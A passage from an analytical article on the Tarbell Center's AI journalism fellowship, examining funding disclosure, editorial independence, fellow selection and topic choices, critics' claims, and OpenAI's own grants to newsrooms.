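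OpenAI complained about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. It declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint. In public, it didn't deny the subpoenas but disputed the motive for them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said they were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

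Readers who distrust Tarbell can check the central facts without relying on its fellow, because people who received subpoenas also posted about them or spoke to other outlets. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) covers a 10 October thread in which Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that OpenAI had asked what his group told former employees, congressional offices and potential investors.

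NBC should still have disclosed the connection from the start. The institute funded reporting grants, not the fellowship, but a gift to one programme can free money for another. Readers would reasonably want to know that a group subjected to OpenAI's tactics had supported the organisation paying the reporter. Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. That is a fair reply to an attack on the story, but it does not address the complaint about disclosure, which NBC evidently accepted.

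### Firewalls and disclosure

According to Abu-Fadel, Crosson says Tarbell has two firewalls. One keeps donors out of Tarbell's decisions, and the other keeps Tarbell out of the decisions of the newsrooms it pays, whose editors assign and edit the stories. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000.

Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support but doesn't make disclosure a condition of payment, and the few known examples suggest that disclosure varies. NBC mentioned the Future of Life Institute's support only after OpenAI complained. But Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a fiercely partisan attack on Tarbell, quotes a standard line at the end of articles stating that a Tarbell grant supported them. The line names Tarbell but not its donors, and Dossier complains that readers have no way of knowing that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation paid for the story.

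Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, advises newsrooms that build AI tools with an AI company's money to name the company, even if the money came through another organisation (*How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, 2026). By the same standard, a newsroom with a Tarbell fellow would name Coefficient Giving. The note NBC added, as the Washington Examiner describes it, names the Future of Life Institute, a much smaller donor to Tarbell.

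A month earlier, Transformer had published a disclosure rule for stories involving its funders. NBC would have avoided the problem by applying the same rule to its fellow. But even that rule wouldn't cover what is probably a more common conflict. Coefficient is a leading funder of AI safety work, so a fellow who interviews a safety researcher may well share a funder with them. Dossier makes a similar point about policy groups, arguing that organisations linked to Moskovitz fund both some of the think tanks that draft AI regulations and journalists who cover them. Tracing the funding of every person quoted would be tedious, but one sentence would be enough to disclose the shared funding when a story is mainly about such a group.

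Tarbell's rules on naming donors are fairly strict. Report for America, which also places reporters in newsrooms, promises hosts full editorial control in its *Fundraising Guidelines*, as Tarbell does. Its threshold for naming donors is lower than Tarbell's, at $5,000, but it gives out the names only on request. It also allows donors to remain anonymous, while Tarbell refuses large anonymous gifts.

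The greater difficulty is that Tarbell's main donors have strong views on the one subject its fellows cover. Other funders face similar conflicts. According to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*, the journalism institute Poynter has released a free toolkit to help funders anticipate and manage them. Tarbell could draw on this toolkit for further safeguards.

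### Does Tarbell tell reporters what to write?

There is no public evidence that Tarbell or its donors have ordered or altered a story. Even Dossier concedes that no public memo gives reporters orders. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said Coefficient was not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows work under the newsrooms' editors, but none would speak on the record.

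Kevin Roose gave a similar account in October 2026. He said Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions when his colleague Casey Newton worked with it through Newton's newsletter, Platformer. The account was secondhand, and Tarbell had just awarded Roose and Newton's new show a large grant.

All these people have some reason to defend the arrangement. But Tarbell has worked with many newsrooms, and an editor who received instructions from it would have had a newsworthy story. Semafor would have been an obvious place to publish it. Semafor ran none of its Tarbell fellow's work before ending the placement, and Tani, its media editor, later wrote critically about the programme. He does not explain why the placement ended or allege any interference.

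Fellows could also censor themselves. They depend on Tarbell for their salaries and any second year, so even without being asked, they might avoid a story that would embarrass Coefficient. But Tani reports that fellows have produced scoops critical of OpenAI and of Anthropic, which he says has ties to Coefficient. The Anthropic scoops are useful evidence against self-censorship. A fellow's investigation of Coefficient itself would be better evidence, but Tani mentions none.

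### Choosing and training the fellows

Tarbell would not need to direct its fellows if it chose people who already shared its funders' concerns. Its early recruitment suggests it was looking for such people. In its call for 2024 applicants, Tarbell said it hoped to build a community of journalists who could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI" and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards". Driving engagement could just mean getting people to discuss the proposals, but it sounds more like campaigning than reporting.

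An advertisement for the 2025 programme is harder to interpret. It said Tarbell expected fellows to bring "their impact-focused perspective" to major newsrooms. Tarbell may have meant "impact" as effective altruists often use it, for how much good something does, or as investigative reporters use it, for the results of a story, such as a resignation or a new law.

The Tarbell Center no longer mentioned safety standards in its call for the 2026 fellowship, but it still said that journalists can drive engagement with specific policy proposals. In its profile on the job site Idealist, Tarbell promises to ignore ideology when choosing both whom and what to fund.

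In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, operations director Sawyer Bernath tried to explain how an organisation that worries about AI can fund people who do not. Crosson had asked for the post but did not review it. Bernath wrote that Tarbell is "not an advocacy org" and often funds reporting it disagrees with. He argued that Tarbell is probably wrong about some things and would never find out if it supported only people who agreed with it. He also wrote that if Tarbell filled newsrooms with reporters convinced that AI might cause human extinction, critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right". He added that editors want ordinary AI stories much more than stories about extinction.

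Bernath's post is more convincing than a statement to the press because he was writing for people who mostly share his worries about AI, and he told those who wanted to be vocal advocates not to apply. But only his first reason is about finding the truth. His second is partly about protecting the cause, since he warned that such manipulation would undermine both Tarbell and efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. His third would be weaker if editors became more interested in extinction. Someone who accepted only the second and third reasons could favour a broad range of reporters now and a narrower one later.

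Host newsrooms provide a separate check, because their editors can presumably reject a candidate who seems more like an activist than a reporter. But they see only the candidates Tarbell sends them. Tarbell could test its claim by asking all applicants the same few questions about AI risk and publishing how the answers of those it chose compared with everyone else's.

Training could influence fellows more subtly. The course introduces them to ideas and possible sources, and reporters on deadline tend to call people they already know. If most of the lecturers worked in AI safety, fellows would probably quote that field more often without meaning to favour it. Tarbell has offered a wider range of contacts, though. For 2025 it promised networking events with experts from leading AI organisations, presumably including some of the companies that fellows would cover. Comparing the speakers with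 the people fellows later quoted would show whether this influence matters much.

### Paying for one subject over others

Dossier's strongest argument is that Tarbell exercises editorial power before anything is published, by deciding which pitches get thousands of dollars. According to Dossier, a panel of judges scores applications for reporting grants, and Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the judges disagree. The firewall between Tarbell and newsrooms cannot prevent that influence, because it protects a story only after Tarbell has decided to fund it.

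Tarbell has been open about its preferences, telling donors in *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* that it funded reporting on current and future harms from advanced AI models, on the inner workings of leading AI companies and on lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Tarbell*, uses almost the same words, so the institute probably adopted Tarbell's description of the programme rather than pushing Tarbell towards stories about harm.

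The six subjects that Roush lists for the June 2026 round are more neutral. A reporter could find good news about AI in labour, China or government, although none of the six is specifically about its benefits. The $10 million programme is more open to such stories. But Abu-Fadel summarises its political priority as how AI companies and "aligned political groups" influence American politics and regulation, and does not mention the groups on the other side, some of which share Tarbell's funders. Tarbell would answer Dossier better by making a large grant for a critical investigation of AI safety campaigners than by issuing another statement about its independence.

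In its appeal to donors, Tarbell also said that it funds stories that "would otherwise go unreported". If that is true, its choices of what to fund change what people read about AI; otherwise, the grants achieve much less than donors hope. Having made this claim, Tarbell can still say that it does not control what reporters conclude, but it cannot consistently say that its money has no effect on coverage.

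Tarbell can defend its choice of subjects on their merits. Crosson told Tani that AI companies are becoming some of the most powerful entities in the world and that investigating them is exactly what journalists should do. Many editors with no interest in AI safety would agree. Dossier calls Tarbell's work an "influence operation" and says Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 per article, but does not analyse any of the articles.

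### What critics found in the coverage

The Washington Examiner read the 2025 cohort's articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. That is plausible, but the Examiner does not say how many articles it read or what share covered each topic. It also does not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, and the fellows' colleagues may have covered those topics just as often.

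The Examiner acknowledges a handful of positive stories but discounts them, partly because the same fellows often wrote negative ones. Most reporters who cover an industry write both. The Examiner also cites studies showing that negative headlines attract far more attention. This weakens its case, because that attention gives every AI reporter a reason to write negative stories, whoever pays their salary.

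The Examiner makes a similar inference about The Argument, a centre-left publication that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. It points out that The Argument later ran headlines such as "We need to be able to sue AI companies". Those headlines are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was paying for criticism, because the grant's stated purpose was much closer to optimism about technology than to fear of AI.

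Crosson replied to the Examiner that fellows and newsrooms have complete autonomy and that Tarbell supports "a wide range of perspectives". The claim about autonomy does not address the Examiner's concern about which topics fellows cover. The claim about perspectives does, and Tarbell could support it by publishing a breakdown of all the stories it has funded.

Tani's criticism is milder. He thinks fellows have done interesting work and found newsworthy scoops, some of them positive about AI. But he advises editors to "think twice" about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view when trust in the media is at a record low. He worries about how the arrangement looks, even when the stories are good. The American Journalism Project, which funds local news, is also concerned about appearances. Its *Gift Acceptance Policy* says philanthropy must protect editorial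 independence "both real and perceived".

The NBC case partly supports Tani. The funding gave OpenAI a way to challenge an article without disputing its facts, and a newsroom that pays its own reporters avoids that problem. But NBC could have made the complaint much weaker by disclosing the connection on the first day. Turning down the fellow would have left it with one fewer reporter. A media executive at another of Tarbell's partners told Tani that OpenAI was looking for "a conspiracy, instead of inward".

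Tani also acknowledges that news organisations accept other compromises, such as taking a cut of sales of products they recommend. He asked a leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion on Tarbell, but the expert declined, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

### OpenAI also pays newsrooms

Tofel reports that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. This is close to the $26 million Tarbell has raised in total. OpenAI gave some of the money through its own fund and some through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, both occasional consulting clients of Tofel's. It has also made several large separate gifts. In September 2026, it promised Lenfest's AI fellowships another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another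 $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

OpenAI's interest is more obviously commercial. Tofel thinks OpenAI probably sees the grants as marketing that will encourage newsrooms to use its products and perhaps reduce pressure for regulation. OpenAI is also fighting news organisations in court over the use of their articles to build its models. Tofel does not object to how newsrooms are using the money, much of which supports new uses of AI, but he warns that larger gifts make it more tempting to go easy on the donor.

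Tarbell's money is less commercial than OpenAI's, but it pays for coverage of AI itself, so its funders' views matter more directly. A newsroom that uses an OpenAI grant to build a search tool for its archive can still let its reporters cover OpenAI as they like. OpenAI's grants to newsrooms do not make its complaint to NBC wrong, but the standard it asked NBC to meet should also apply when newsrooms it supports cover OpenAI.

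Tofel would not tell newsrooms to refuse either source. He has long resisted vetting donors for their politics, because a newsroom that bans some donors raises doubts about whether it can cover them fairly and seems to endorse the rest. He worries much less about gifts from people who got rich from AI than about corporate money, partly because there will probably be many such individual donors with different motives. Tarbell still depends too heavily on Coefficient to be protected by that variety of donors.
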